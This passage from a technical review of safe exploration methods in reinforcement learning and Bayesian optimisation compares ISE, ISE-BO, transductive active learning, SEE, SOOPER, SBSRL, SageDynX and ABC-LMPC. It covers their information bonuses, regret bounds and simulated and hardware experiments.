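Mantiuk and colleagues counted deaths but did not forbid them, so their experiment did not test a bonus under a hard constraint. Empowerment made the learner more careful only because, in this maze, it had little control near the danger. A safe learner would have excluded the lava, and any ice from which it might slide into the lava, before computing any bonus. The bonus would then affect only how many steps the learner wasted. The tests by Hou and colleagues and the analysis by Viteri and colleagues include no safety constraints either.

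### What a reading reveals about somewhere else

Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), the 2022 algorithm by Bottero and colleagues, uses the last bonus in the table. For every certified point x and every other point z, it asks how much a reading at x would reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It then measures at the x that belongs to the best pair:

x = arg max over x in the safe set, max over all z, of I(reading at x; label of z).

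The label is 1 if g(z) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The exact calculation requires an average over every reading that might come back, and that integral has no closed form. Bottero and colleagues get around this by approximating the entropy of the label, in bits, as

H(z) ≈ exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2)).

This follows the true curve closely. It equals 1 when the estimate is exactly on the threshold and falls towards 0 as the estimate moves away or the uncertainty shrinks. With this approximation the average has an exact solution. For a point whose estimate is 0, such as the slope, the bonus becomes

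I ≈ 1 − √[(s² + σ²(1 − ρ²)) / (s² + σ²(1 − 0.08ρ²))],

where σ is the standard deviation at x, s is the noise there and ρ is the correlation between the safety values at x and z. The values for the ledge are σ = 0.6, s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, which give 0.52 bits. If the correlation is zero, or the noise is overwhelming, the fraction approaches 1 and the bonus disappears. The formula therefore accounts for noise and for relevance without a separate rule for either.

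ISE needs no list of expanders and no Lipschitz constant, since the Gaussian process determines both the safe set and the bonus. It usually measures near the edge of the safe set because measurements there give the most information about points outside. Since z may also lie inside the safe set, the algorithm works on reducing the remaining uncertainty inside once it can learn little more about the points outside.

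The safety guarantee is the usual one, but the exploration guarantee was weaker in 2022. If the safe set stops growing, the variance everywhere inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. The algorithm therefore can't remain uncertain about a region from which it could have expanded the set, but the guarantee doesn't establish how large the set will become.

### Tests against rules based on width

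Bottero and colleagues first compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, which measures at the expander with the widest interval. They drew 100 two-dimensional safety functions from a Gaussian process and allowed 100 measurements on each. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as every version of StageOpt they tried, and StageOpt's results depended heavily on its Lipschitz constant.

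In a one-dimensional example, the safety function e⁻ˣ + 0.05 is steep on the left and flattens out just above the threshold on the right. If the Lipschitz constant is too low, nearly every point counts as an expander, and StageOpt wastes measurements on the left, where points are clearly safe. If the constant is too high, no point on the right counts as an expander, and exploration stops.

But ISE did no better on the random functions than a simpler rule that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause introduced in 2016. Their rule treats a point as an expander if adding a reading at its upper confidence bound to the Gaussian process would enlarge the safe set. It still picks the point with the widest confidence interval. Much of ISE's advantage over StageOpt in this test may therefore come from not using the Lipschitz constant rather than from measuring information. ISE and StageOpt also needed similar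 numbers of measurements to find the safe settings of a controller balancing a pole on a cart.

ISE's advantage was clearest when noise differed between regions. In nine and ten dimensions, with two equally good peaks and a different noise level around each, ISE found better safe points than both alternatives. The alternatives kept measuring on the noisy side as if those readings were as informative as the others, and their safe sets stayed small. This is the problem of the dusty and clean expanders, where measuring information should make a difference. These experiments give much less reason to switch to ISE when the instrument is equally precise everywhere.

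All the experiments used a fixed confidence multiplier of 2, which gives a safety guarantee for each measurement separately but not for the whole run.

### Expansion that stops too early

An engineer tuning a controller wants a good setting as well as a large safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* shows how the obvious extension, replacing information about safety with information about the best achievable performance, can fail when performance and safety are separate functions.

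In its example, the best safe setting lies beyond the right end of the initial safe set, but performance is poor at that end and looks promising near the left. Like the reward-seeking rover on the track, the algorithm therefore keeps measuring on the left and never certifies the settings beyond the right end as safe.

The 2024 algorithm, ISE-BO, therefore computes how much information a measurement at each certified point would give about the safety of some other point, and how much it would give about the best value. It then measures at the point where the larger of the two amounts is highest. Both are in the same units, so no extra weight is strictly necessary, although the comparison works best if performance and safety have similar scales.

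The new theory also closes the gap left in 2022. On a finite set of settings, ISE eventually certifies the largest reachable safe set with a chosen probability. That set is built up from the seed, and each step adds every setting that any Gaussian process consistent with the true function would certify once it knew the current safe set to within ε. ISE-BO also reduces the uncertainty at the best setting in that set below any chosen level.

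The proof gives limited support for preferring information, because it also applies to measuring where the variance is greatest. It covers any rule whose bonus at the chosen point is at most a constant times the variance there and at least some increasing function of the largest variance in the safe set.

The variance rule also has a far better bound on the number of measurements. For ISE, the lower limit on the bonus contains the factor exp(−0.46M²/v), where v is the variance and M bounds the size of the estimates in the safe set. With M = 2, a noise variance of 0.1 and a target variance of 0.1, ISE's bound is at least tens of millions of times larger than the variance rule's. It is this large for the same reason that ISE saves measurements in practice. A point far above the threshold is almost certainly safe, so ISE gives it almost no bonus, but the proof needs every point to be measured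 well. As with GoOSE, the case for ISE therefore has to rest on experiments.

In most of those experiments, ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt, including on 50 pairs of random functions and in tuning a simulated rotary pendulum. The version that sought only the best value did comparably well when performance and safety were the same function, but very poorly when they were independent, as expected from the example. ISE-BO again clearly beat SafeOpt when noise was uneven, this time in four and six dimensions. It also did better on a function that stayed just above the safety threshold over a long stretch, unless SafeOpt had a suitable Lipschitz constant.

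### Choosing what to learn about

ISE and ISE-BO still expand the safe set in every direction, even toward regions that cannot contain a good solution. *Transductive Active Learning* addresses this by having the designer specify a sample space S, where the learner may measure, and a target space A, which it should learn about. The two spaces may overlap or be entirely separate.

The ITL rule picks the measurement in S that gives the most information about all the values in A together. VTL picks the measurement in S that leaves the smallest total variance in A. For safe tuning, S is the pessimistic set, and A contains every setting that might be safe and might also be better than the best certified one. The learner therefore does not expand the safe set towards regions where it has ruled out finding the optimum.

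In this framework, part of the disagreement over the bonus is about which target set A to choose. If A includes every point the learner may measure, and noise is the same everywhere, ITL reduces to measuring the most uncertain point. Narrowing A to points that could be optimal directs exploration toward finding the optimum.

The theory also sets out what cannot be learned from inside the safe set. The variance at a target x after n measurements satisfies

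σₙ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C γ(n)/√n.

Here η²(x) is the variance that would remain if the learner knew the function perfectly throughout S, γ(n) is the most information that n measurements in S could provide about A, and C is a constant. In the rover example, the correlation is 0.9, so even perfect knowledge of the ledge alone would leave 19% of the slope's variance. A smaller target space usually has a smaller γ(n), so the bound falls faster. The proof assumes that measurements have diminishing returns, which may hold only approximately when the targets lie outside the sample space.

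The experiments covered a one-dimensional function, a two-dimensional "island" with a coral reef to view from its shore, and a simulated quadcopter. Each quadcopter trial was a three-second flight with four controller settings, and the vehicle had to stay at least half a metre above the ground. ITL and VTL matched or beat SafeOpt on all three tasks, even when SafeOpt was given the true Lipschitz constants. ISE did badly on the island because it enlarged the safe set without regard to the view. ISE-BO did not beat ITL or VTL on any task.

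GoOSE failed on the one-dimensional function and the quadcopter. Its planner could propose a distant target that was actually poor, and GoOSE would then take many measurements trying to determine whether that target was safe. This weakens the case for goal-directed exploration only where the planner chooses poor targets. The navigation tests in the previous section avoided this problem by giving GoOSE a fixed destination.

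Another experiment involves the pit from the first section. A learner that relies on a Lipschitz constant can never certify safe ground beyond it. ITL used a Gaussian process whose kernel assumed a repeating pattern, and from readings on two safe stretches it certified a third beyond the pit. SafeOpt did not find that third stretch in 100 measurements. ITL's result depends entirely on the assumed pattern, and if the pattern did not continue, the same reasoning could certify a dangerous setting.

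### The cost of computing it, and machines that move

Information about safety takes more computation than a standard deviation. ISE searches over pairs of points, so it searches over twice as many numbers as there are controller settings to tune. On a grid with 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 standard deviations to compute but 100 million pairs. ISE uses a continuous search instead of a grid, but the problem has many local optima, so the search may miss the best pair. In higher dimensions, Bottero and colleagues restrict each search to a randomly chosen line, and the quadcopter test used a similar shortcut.

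ITL has to account for the dependence between all its targets, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them. VTL only adds up the reductions in variance, and it performed slightly better in the tuning experiments. Hou and colleagues argue that information-gain methods in general are hard to scale to camera images because they need a full probability distribution over models.

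All the tests of ISE, ISE-BO, ITL and VTL described here involve choosing points or controller settings. Some of the machines move, but each trial starts afresh, and the next trial can use any setting certified as safe. Bottero and colleagues write, but do not test, that their criterion also applies directly to the rover problem, because SafeMDP and GoOSE choose measurements by the same principles as SafeOpt.

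For a rover that knows its own dynamics, switching from novelty to information about safety looks manageable. The exploration theorem of Prajapat and colleagues allows measurements in any order as long as each has a confidence width of at least ε. A controller could therefore rank the qualifying points by how much they reveal about the safety of other places, keep the same guarantee of return, and still explore everything it safely can. It would also need to weigh that information against the driving required to collect it.

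ISE is harder to apply when the dynamics are unknown. Its formula works because a single Gaussian value decides whether a point is safe. Whether a planned manoeuvre is safe depends on a sequence of uncertain states, so the probability that it is safe no longer has such a simple form. A planner can still add up standard deviations along the route, which helps explain why controllers for moving machines use that cruder bonus.

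## The case for exploring while pursuing the task

A planner that adds up standard deviations along its route can add the task's reward to the same total, so it can explore and pursue the task in a single run. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers argued that a safe learner should do this from its first episode instead of setting aside a phase for expanding the safe set. Wendl and colleagues object that expanding first wastes computation and experiments on training an extra policy unrelated to the task. They add that the usual guarantees cover only the final policy, so the learner may perform arbitrarily badly until it reaches that policy.

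Suppose the best safe policy earns 100 per episode. One learner spends 50 episodes expanding its safe set, earning 20 in each, and then earns 98 in each of the next 150. Another starts at 60, improves steadily to 98 over 100 episodes and stays there. Both end up 2 short of the best policy, a gap known as simple regret. Their cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all 200 episodes, is 4,300 for the first learner and about 2,300 for the second. Cumulative regret matters a lot for a machine that has to work while it learns, but very little for one that can practise before it goes into service.

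Researchers who want to explore during the task disagree about whether the learner still needs an exploration bonus.

### Learning the model and enlarging the safe set

Exploring during the task works only if data from the task also enlarge the safe set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* explains how this happens when the dynamics are unknown. It treats learning the model and enlarging the safe set as one process because each depends on the other.

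Here the safe set is a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs. The model gives each pair a list of possible next states. A pair belongs to the zone only if its state meets the constraint and every next state on its list also forms a pair in the zone with some action. Shorter lists therefore allow a larger zone, which in turn provides more data for shortening the lists.

The algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), alternates between finding the largest zone that is safe under the current model and exploring that zone to refine the model. It tries every state-action pair in the zone and reduces each pair's list of possible next states to the one observed. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to shorten the lists for pairs outside the zone. For example, suppose positions on a line are whole numbers, anything above 4 is unsafe, and an action at position 2 has led to position 3. If the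 Lipschitz constant is 1, the same action at position 3 can lead only to 2, 3 or 4. If the list for that pair ran from 1 to 5, the learner can remove 1 and 5. The pair had been excluded from the zone because it might lead to 5, so it can now join if 2, 3 and 4 all have safe actions.

The proof that this process settles down is short:

1. Crossing out next states never lengthens a list, so the model can only become more precise.
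2. A zone that is safe with long lists is still safe with shorter ones, so the zone can only grow.
3. With finitely many states and actions, there can be only finitely many changes, so eventually a round changes nothing.
4. Crossing out in stages gives the same lists as starting again from the original model with the final zone. When nothing changes, the zone is therefore the largest for the model, and the model is the most precise for the zone.

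In simulated tests, SEE violated no constraints. On a double integrator, a point that the controller speeds up or slows down along a line, SEE with the default settings took 8 rounds to reach 100% of the zone that a perfect model would allow. On a pendulum, it reached about 52% in 14 rounds. Either the equilibrium is smaller there, or the algorithm stopped short of it. Finding every next state that can be ruled out is NP-hard, so SEE uses a faster test that misses some.

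SEE's results on the double integrator were very sensitive to the Lipschitz constant. With the true value of 1.73, or a slightly conservative 1.90, SEE found the whole zone. With 2.00, it stopped after two rounds, having found about 1% of the zone.

This supports only part of the case for exploring during the task. Any measurement near the edge can enlarge the zone, whatever the reason for taking it, but a learner that follows its reward may never go there, like the rover on the track. SEE avoids this problem by ignoring the task and trying everything in the zone. The researchers also assume they can start the system in any state. A learner that pursues its task needs some other incentive to visit places that look unrewarding.

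### SOOPER's single objective

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses a bonus to provide that reason. On the real machine, its switching rule hands control to the fallback policy before the cost budget can run out. The learner trains its own policy in episodes simulated with the model it has learned so far. An episode ends when the fallback policy would have taken over, and the learner then receives a final reward equal to the lowest total that the fallback policy would earn from that state under any plausible model.

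Suppose a car has to reach a goal behind some obstacles, and the fallback policy would take a wide, slow route that earns a reward of at least 40. If the car heads for a narrow gap and triggers the handover to the fallback, the episode ends and it receives 40. If it finds a way through that stays within the cost budget even under pessimistic estimates, it receives 70. Training therefore favours policies that avoid the handover, but only where they can do better than the fallback. Training also doesn't have to balance reward against cost, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used.

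The learner picks the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r̃(sₜ, aₜ) + (λ_explore + λ_expand) ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)].

Here r̃ is the task reward, or the final reward when the episode ends early, and ‖σ‖ is the size of the model's standard deviation. The two weights multiply the same quantity, so only their sum affects the learner's behaviour. In the proof, the exploration weight, λ_explore, accounts for errors in predicting how much reward a policy will earn. The expansion weight, λ_expand, accounts for the reward lost when the machine hands over too early while following a safe policy.

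The proof splits the regret of each episode into these two losses and shows that the model's uncertainty along the trajectory limits both. The policy with the highest score either performs well or passes through uncertain states, and the data from those states reduce later losses. Over N episodes, with a chosen probability, the cumulative regret is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the most information that the data from about N log N steps could provide. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the bound on the average regret to a tenth. In fact Γ grows, and the bound on the average falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. That is a demanding condition, although very smooth dynamics meet it.

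The proof gives formulas for both weights, but the values they produce are too large to use. The expansion weight grows roughly with the cube of the uncertainty penalty in the switching rule. In the earlier example, one factor of that penalty was 297, and its cube is about 26 million. A bonus that large would outweigh the task objective, so a designer has to find a workable weight by experiment.

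### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. They trained the fallback policies on slightly wrong dynamics to imitate the gap between a simulator and a real machine. SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout training on every task. No other method that stayed within the budget earned noticeably more reward. SOOPER also worked on a cart-and-pole task with only camera images as input.

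The hardware test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. In five runs, the fallback policy came from a simulator, and SOOPER ended with about twice that policy's reward while satisfying the safety constraint throughout. In another five runs, the fallback policy was trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes' worth, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

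Other experiments tested the parts separately. When simulated episodes did not end at the handover, costs stayed high on two tasks, because training did not reflect that the fallback policy would take over. The fallback policy also helped as a starting point. In a navigation task where the researchers halved the size of the goal, learners that started from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, while SOOPER, which started from a policy trained on the larger goal, succeeded.

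These results show that a learner can improve at its task without breaking its safety limit. They give little evidence of how much a learner loses by using a separate expansion phase, because none of the rival algorithms had one. SOOPER's main support on that question is its regret bound.

### A minimum of information instead of a bonus

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues objected that bonuses need careful tuning and can make a learner explore too much or too little. Their algorithm, SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. In each episode it looks for the policy π that maximises

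J_r(π, μ)

subject to J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_m, and J_s(π, μ) ≥ d_s.

The three J terms are the expected totals over an episode of reward, cost and the model's standard deviation. μ is the average model, d is the cost budget, Δ is a safety margin, and d_s is the minimum amount of information, measured here by total uncertainty.

If the policy with the highest predicted reward already passes through enough uncertain states, the last condition changes nothing. Otherwise, the learner gives up as little predicted reward as it can to meet the condition. Once no safe policy meets the condition, the learner drops it and pursues only reward from then on.

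The safe set is the set of policies that meet the cost limit in every sampled model. After each episode, SBSRL trims the samples to fit within the latest confidence bounds. This makes the samples more alike, so a policy has to be safe under a narrower range of dynamics, and more policies qualify.

This protects the real machine only if at least one sample is close to the true dynamics. Let p be a lower limit on the chance that a single sample stays within ζ of the truth everywhere. For n state variables,

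p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where B limits how complicated the true dynamics can be, and φ(ζ) rises as ζ shrinks. The chance that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)^M. To keep it below δ, the learner needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

Suppose B is 2, φ(ζ) is 3 and δ is 1%. The learner then needs about 101,000 samples with two state variables and about 2.2 billion with four. A larger ζ reduces the number of samples but makes the learner more cautious, because the safety margin Δ is proportional to ζ and to the square of the episode length.

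Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 neural networks in the larger ones. They describe their bound on the number of samples as a worst case, and found that far fewer kept the learner safe. In a cart-and-pole test, 5 networks were enough, and adding more pushed the cost further below its limit but slightly lowered the reward.

The theorem for SBSRL also limits the number of episodes before exploration ends and guarantees a final policy close to the best the learner can safely reach. Like the theorem for *ActSafe*, it does not bound regret during learning. SBSRL also stops exploring only when every remaining safe policy would yield too little information, including policies unrelated to the task. In the worst case, it therefore learns everything it safely can. The information constraint may spread this exploration over useful episodes, but the evidence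 for this is experimental.

### SBSRL against ActSafe

In the clearest experiment, Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with two versions of *ActSafe* on swinging up a simulated pendulum. One version explored for three episodes before pursuing the reward, and the other explored for five. Over five runs, SBSRL found a near-optimal policy sooner than either version. In the first episode the information constraint made little difference, because the policy with the highest predicted reward was already informative enough.

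The algorithms used the same number of sampled models and the same sampling procedure, so the comparison is a fair test of how they explore. But the pendulum's reward increases steadily as it nears upright, so an algorithm that pursues the reward also visits the states it needs to learn about. On the sparse-reward cart-and-pole task described earlier, *ActSafe* did better than a learner with an uncertainty bonus. The two results are compatible if a separate exploration phase helps mainly when the reward doesn't guide exploration.

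Vignola and colleagues also tried SBSRL on a real race car, in the same kind of test as SOOPER's. After training on 25,000 recorded steps, it improved its reward over 75 episodes in each of three runs and stayed within the cost budget. A version that used the average of the networks' cost predictions incurred higher costs. This result supports checking every network separately, but it does not test the information constraint, because both versions used it.

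### Learning the dynamics without resets

SOOPER and SBSRL start each episode by resetting the machine to a starting state. In 2025, Prajapat and colleagues showed how to learn unknown dynamics in a single unbroken run. The controller looks for a policy that, under every plausible model, keeps the machine safe and returns it to the known safe set. Under at least one of these models, the policy must also reach a state and action where the model's confidence width is at least ε_d.

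The machine may miss that state because its model of the dynamics is wrong, but it still learns from the miss. If the model had been accurate everywhere along the path the machine actually took, the machine would have ended up close to that state. A large miss therefore means that it passed through at least one place where the model was poor, and it now has a measurement from there.

The proof makes this exact. Suppose the controller wants at least one measurement where the confidence width is ε_c or more. It has to plan for a somewhat larger width:

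ε_d = ε_c + L_w S (ε_c + η), with S = Σ (L + L_w)ⁱ for i from 0 to H − 1.

Here η is the largest possible disturbance, H is the number of steps in the plan, and L and L_w bound how quickly the dynamics and the confidence width change from one state to another. S accounts for how errors build up along the plan. If every width along the actual path were below ε_c, the actual and planned paths would stay so close that the width at the planned state would be below ε_d, which contradicts the plan.

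With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, no disturbance and ε_c = 0.01, a 10-step plan needs an uncertainty width of about 0.026. A 30-step plan needs about 0.17 because small errors have more time to grow. Longer plans make it harder to find a state that is uncertain enough, so the controller may stop exploring while its model is less precise.

### Stopping when the task no longer needs more data

Prajapat and colleagues use this argument in SageDynX, an algorithm that learns only as much about the dynamics as the task requires. It calculates the highest reward that any plausible model allows and a pessimistic estimate of the reward that a certified policy can earn. If these are 100 and 97 and the designer accepts a gap of 5, the algorithm stops exploring, even if much of the dynamics is still unknown. SBSRL would keep exploring as long as any safe policy was informative enough.

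If the gap is too large, SageDynX plans another informative trajectory and can favour one that stays close to the most promising route. Like the group's 2024 MPC scheme, it replans after each useful measurement and returns to the safe set only if it finds nothing informative from where it is. Like SBSRL, it imposes the minimum amount of information as a constraint, so it needs no bonus.

In the worst case, SageDynX still has to learn the dynamics everywhere it safely can. Prajapat and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do much better in that case if the dynamics are very smooth. For rougher dynamics, there is a larger gap between what their algorithm needs and what they can prove any algorithm needs.

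They tested it on two simulated machines, with ten runs each:

- A drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. Its state had six variables.
- A race car had to follow a reference line around an oval track without leaving it. Its state had four variables.

The researchers compared SageDynX with a controller that learned nothing new and a two-stage controller that explored first. The two-stage controller explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, long enough for the reference point to complete the heart once and the track twice. The researchers measured regret by the distance from a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative on both machines, and the researchers saw no constraint violations. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per step for the car, roughly half the time available.

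This is the most direct evidence that a separate expansion phase reduces performance, because the two-stage controller used a similar method of safe exploration and also needed no resets. The size of the difference depends on the set-up, though. The researchers chose how long the two-stage controller explored, and a shorter phase might have reduced its performance much less. The models were also easy to learn, since each was a weighted combination of fixed functions (21 for the drone and nine for the car) and only the weights were unknown. A machine with more to learn would have to spend longer exploring under either method.

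### A tuned weight or a minimum

Suppose a car can choose between three safe policies:

| Policy | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 3 |
| Short detour | 8 | 6 |
| Long wander | 3 | 12 |

The designer wants the car to take the short detour, where it learns twice as much as on the direct route for a small loss of reward. An exploration bonus achieves this only if its weight is between 0.67 and 0.83. The car takes the direct route if the weight is lower and wanders if it is higher. Rescaling the reward, for instance by counting in cents instead of dollars, changes this range. If the detour earned 7 instead of 8, no weight would make the car choose it.

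With an information constraint, any minimum above 3 and up to 6 selects the detour. Rescaling the reward does not change this choice, and the constraint would still select the detour if its reward were 7. This supports Vignola and colleagues' claim that a constraint is easier to set.

But a constraint can behave worse later. Suppose the designer has set the minimum at 5 and the car learns enough to halve all three uncertainties. Only the long wander now qualifies, with an uncertainty of 6, so the car must give up most of its reward. With a bonus weight of 0.75 instead, the car would have taken the detour at first and would now switch to the direct route. A bonus fades as the car learns, while a fixed minimum becomes harder to meet until no policy meets it and exploration suddenly ends. The theory behind SBSRL lowers the minimum slowly over time, but the researchers kept it fixed in their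 Gaussian process experiments because that made training more stable.

The two approaches are also closer in practice than in theory. In those experiments, SBSRL's planner enforced the minimum only through a penalty, equal to a fixed weight times the missing amount of information. This penalty works exactly like a bonus until the minimum is reached, after which extra information adds nothing to the plan's score. That makes the weight much easier to choose. In the original example, with a minimum of 5, any weight above 1 makes the car take the detour, and no weight makes it wander. The advantage comes from the cap on how much information the learner tries to collect, and a designer could put the same cap on a bonus.

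Wendl and colleagues varied the bonus weight on a cart-and-pole task and found a single best value. With too small a bonus, the learner failed to enlarge its safe set, and with too large a bonus, it spent too long exploring, although the choice mattered less as the number of episodes grew. Vignola and colleagues report that SBSRL is not very sensitive to the minimum, but that it also has a best range. If the minimum is too low, learning takes more episodes. If it is too high, no policy can meet it, so the constraint soon switches off and the learner explores too little, as if it had no constraint.

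The only direct comparison between SOOPER and SBSRL covers five simulated tasks, including ones with a race car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models from recorded data and ran each algorithm five times from each model. SBSRL stayed within the cost budget in every episode and earned more reward than the safe alternatives. The comparison looks fair because four of its seven authors had also worked on SOOPER, and both algorithms used a similar neural network design and started from the same data.

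It does not show, however, that the information constraint was the reason. SOOPER can switch to its fallback policy partway through an episode, while SBSRL checks each policy against every network in advance and never switches. If SOOPER's cost estimate is too conservative, it will spend much of each episode following a mediocre fallback policy, regardless of its bonus. Separating the two effects would require running both kinds of exploration with the same safety mechanism and tuning both equally carefully. Until then, the constraint has performed better in experiments, but only the bonus comes with a proven limit on how much performance the learner loses while learning.

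## Can the controller start from new states and stay feasible?

SOOPER and SBSRL begin every episode at a starting state chosen in advance. A machine in service may have to start wherever its last job ended or wherever someone put it down. A larger safe set should help because it enlarges the controller domain, but the planning problem may still have no solution at a new starting state, or it may be solvable at first and become infeasible a few steps later.

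Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this most directly in their 2020 work on *ABC-LMPC*. The method is a form of learning MPC, in which a controller repeats a task and each new plan must end in a state visited during an earlier successful attempt. Most earlier versions started every attempt from the same state, but *ABC-LMPC* moves the start outward as it learns.

### Going out and coming back

Each iteration has two phases. The controller first carries out the task from the current start, and the states it could pass through join the safe set. It then makes an excursion. From some state in the safe set, it looks for a sequence of H′ policies that minimises

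E[Σ C_E(xᵢ, uᵢ)] for i from 0 to H′ − 1,

where C_E is the exploration cost. Every state on the way must meet the constraints, and the last one must lie in the safe set, whatever the disturbances. In between, the machine may leave the safe set, and the exploration cost determines where it goes. The next iteration starts from one of the states on this excursion.

Suppose a cart can move up to 1 metre per step along a track. Its goal is at 0, its safe set extends to 10 metres, and it plans 4 steps ahead, so its domain extends to 14. Starting from 10, the cart can go out to 12 and return to 10 in 4 steps. The next iteration starts at 12. As the cart drives from there to the goal, the ground between 10 and 12 joins the safe set, and the domain then extends to 16. If wind could push the cart outward by up to 0.25 metres per step, it could push it a full metre over the 4 steps. A fixed sequence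 of moves could then take the cart only to 11.

The excursion finds a point in a useful direction that is already in the domain, and only the task run from that point enlarges the domain. The point at 12 metres qualified because the cart could get back from there in time. An appendix describes a variant that also adds the excursion's own states to the safe set, but the experiments didn't use it.

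### Two proofs and their conditions

In *ABC-LMPC*, a planning problem is feasible if its expected cost is finite. Each plan's cost includes an estimate of the cost remaining after the plan ends, and that estimate is infinite outside the safe set. The proof of recursive feasibility adapts the shift-and-append argument to random disturbances. The appended step comes from an earlier controller, which can finish the task at a finite expected cost from wherever the old plan ends. This step ends in the safe set because the set contains every state the earlier controller could reach, so the new plan has a finite expected cost too.

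The domain never shrinks because the controller keeps the safe sets from all its iterations. Any plan that ended in the old collection also ends in the new one, so every state in the old domain is in the new domain.

That proof would hold even if the domain never grew. Growth depends on the excursions, and no theorem establishes how far they will get. The feasibility proof also applies only to a start that is already in the domain, so an engineer can't use it to check whether a particular new state belongs there.

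A third theorem shows that the expected cost of the task never rises from one iteration to the next, but only if the start state stays the same. If the start moves farther from the goal, the cost can rise.

### Tests on three simulated machines

In every test, the exploration cost was the distance to a start state the researchers wanted the controller to reach. The task cost was the number of steps spent outside the goal. Each result is an average over five runs.

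The simplest machine was a point mass that had to get round an obstacle to a goal at the origin. It began with 100 poor demonstrations from (−25, 0), which took about 45 steps on average. The researchers chose two distant starts, (−70, 0) and (−60, −20). By iteration 4 the controller was starting from about x = −42 in both cases, and it then progressed as follows:

| Iteration | Start, toward (−70, 0) | Steps | Start, toward (−60, −20) | Steps |
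|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (−54.1, 0.1) | 22.8 | (−54.6, −14.2) | 25.6 |
| 12 | (−61.2, 2.7) | 25.0 | (−58.8, −20.3) | 27.2 |
| 16 | (−70.3, −0.3) | 32.6 | (−60.6, −20.2) | 21.0 |
| 20 | (−70.4, 0.1) | 29.4 | (−60.5, −19.6) | 22.4 |

The researchers compared *ABC-LMPC* with SAVED, their group's earlier algorithm, which learns a task from demonstrations. They gave SAVED 100 demonstrations from each distant start. Its best run took 21 steps from (−70, 0) and 23 from (−60, −20). *ABC-LMPC* matched it from one start and took about 40% longer from the other, without demonstrations from either. The comparison is rough because it sets the average of five runs against SAVED's single best run, which favours SAVED, while *ABC-LMPC* was given the dynamics, which SAVED had to learn.

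The researchers also chose the distant starts so that *ABC-LMPC* could not manage them without excursions. Given only the demonstrations from the original start, the controller still failed from the distant ones after 30 iterations. This is good evidence that it needs the start to move gradually to succeed from them.

The second machine was an arm with seven joints, moving in a plane around a circular obstacle. Its tip originally started at (7, 0), and within 16 iterations the controller could start with the tip at (−1, 0), on the other side of the arm's base. The number of steps was again comparable to SAVED's best of 24.

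The pendulum task had no demonstrations. The first goal was to hang down, and the excursions started the pendulum higher and higher. Measured from upright, the starting angle was about 200° at iteration 3, 74° at iteration 6 and 54° at iteration 9. The researchers then changed the goal to standing upright. By iteration 18, the pendulum started less than a degree from upright and stayed within the goal for the whole run. In every iteration, it reached the goal set at the time.

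No run on any machine violated a constraint. In separate tests on the point mass and the arm, the researchers moved the goal instead of the start after two iterations. The controller reached the new goal at once without hitting the obstacle.

### Starts that had already passed a check

These results show that the start can move a long way without a failure, but the starts were not arbitrary. The researchers ran each excursion five times and took a new start from its path only if all five runs ended back in the safe set. Otherwise, they tried again from another state. They never started the machine from a random state near the edge of the domain.

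Thananjeyan and colleagues could check as many excursions as they liked in simulation because the dynamics were known. A robot with a poor model would have to try some of them on real hardware. The researchers don't report how many excursions failed the check, which would matter a great deal on hardware.

The number of runs also limits how much we can conclude from the absence of failures. Five runs in each of 20 iterations make about 100 runs per target. If each run had a 3% chance of failing, all 100 would succeed about one time in twenty, so we cannot rule out a failure rate near 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence for any single start is much weaker, because five runs would all succeed about one time in twenty even if each had a 45% chance of failing.

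### A safe set made of samples

The theory requires every state the system could reach under any disturbance. The researchers had only the states recorded in five runs per iteration, so they counted every state within a fixed distance of a recorded one as safe. They acknowledge that the resulting set is not strictly invariant.

For the point mass, this distance was 2, measured over position and velocity together. Suppose the controller has recorded a state in which the mass moves toward the goal at 1 unit per step. A state at the same position, but moving away from the goal at 1 unit per step, is exactly 2 away, so it counts as safe even if no run has ever visited a similar state. This could matter near an obstacle, though it hardly matters far from one.

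The pendulum experiment departs from the theory in another way, because its goal regions were not control invariant. They covered angles within 45° of hanging or upright, with no limit on speed, so a pendulum swinging fast enough near the edge would leave the region whatever the motor did. Consistent with this, at iteration 12 the pendulum started 32° from upright, already inside the new goal, but spent 36 of its 40 steps outside it.

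The optimiser also treated the constraints as penalties, with 1,000,000 for ending outside the safe set and 100,000,000 for violating a constraint. It chose among a few hundred sampled plans at a time, and if all of them broke a constraint, it would still have picked the one with the lowest objective value. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) criticises this design for making the controller too conservative, and cites reports that the design's sampling method produces infeasible plans when the dynamics are random. Ugo Rosolia worked on both *SIT-LMPC* and *ABC-LMPC*.

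The replacement in *SIT-LMPC* tries many penalty weights in parallel at every step and, among the plans that satisfy the constraints, keeps the one with the lowest objective value. If no plan satisfies them, it uses the plan with the smallest violation. This should find feasible plans more often, but it doesn't guarantee one. *SIT-LMPC* also goes back to starting every iteration from the same state, so it adds no evidence about new starting states.

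### Distance was the only exploration cost

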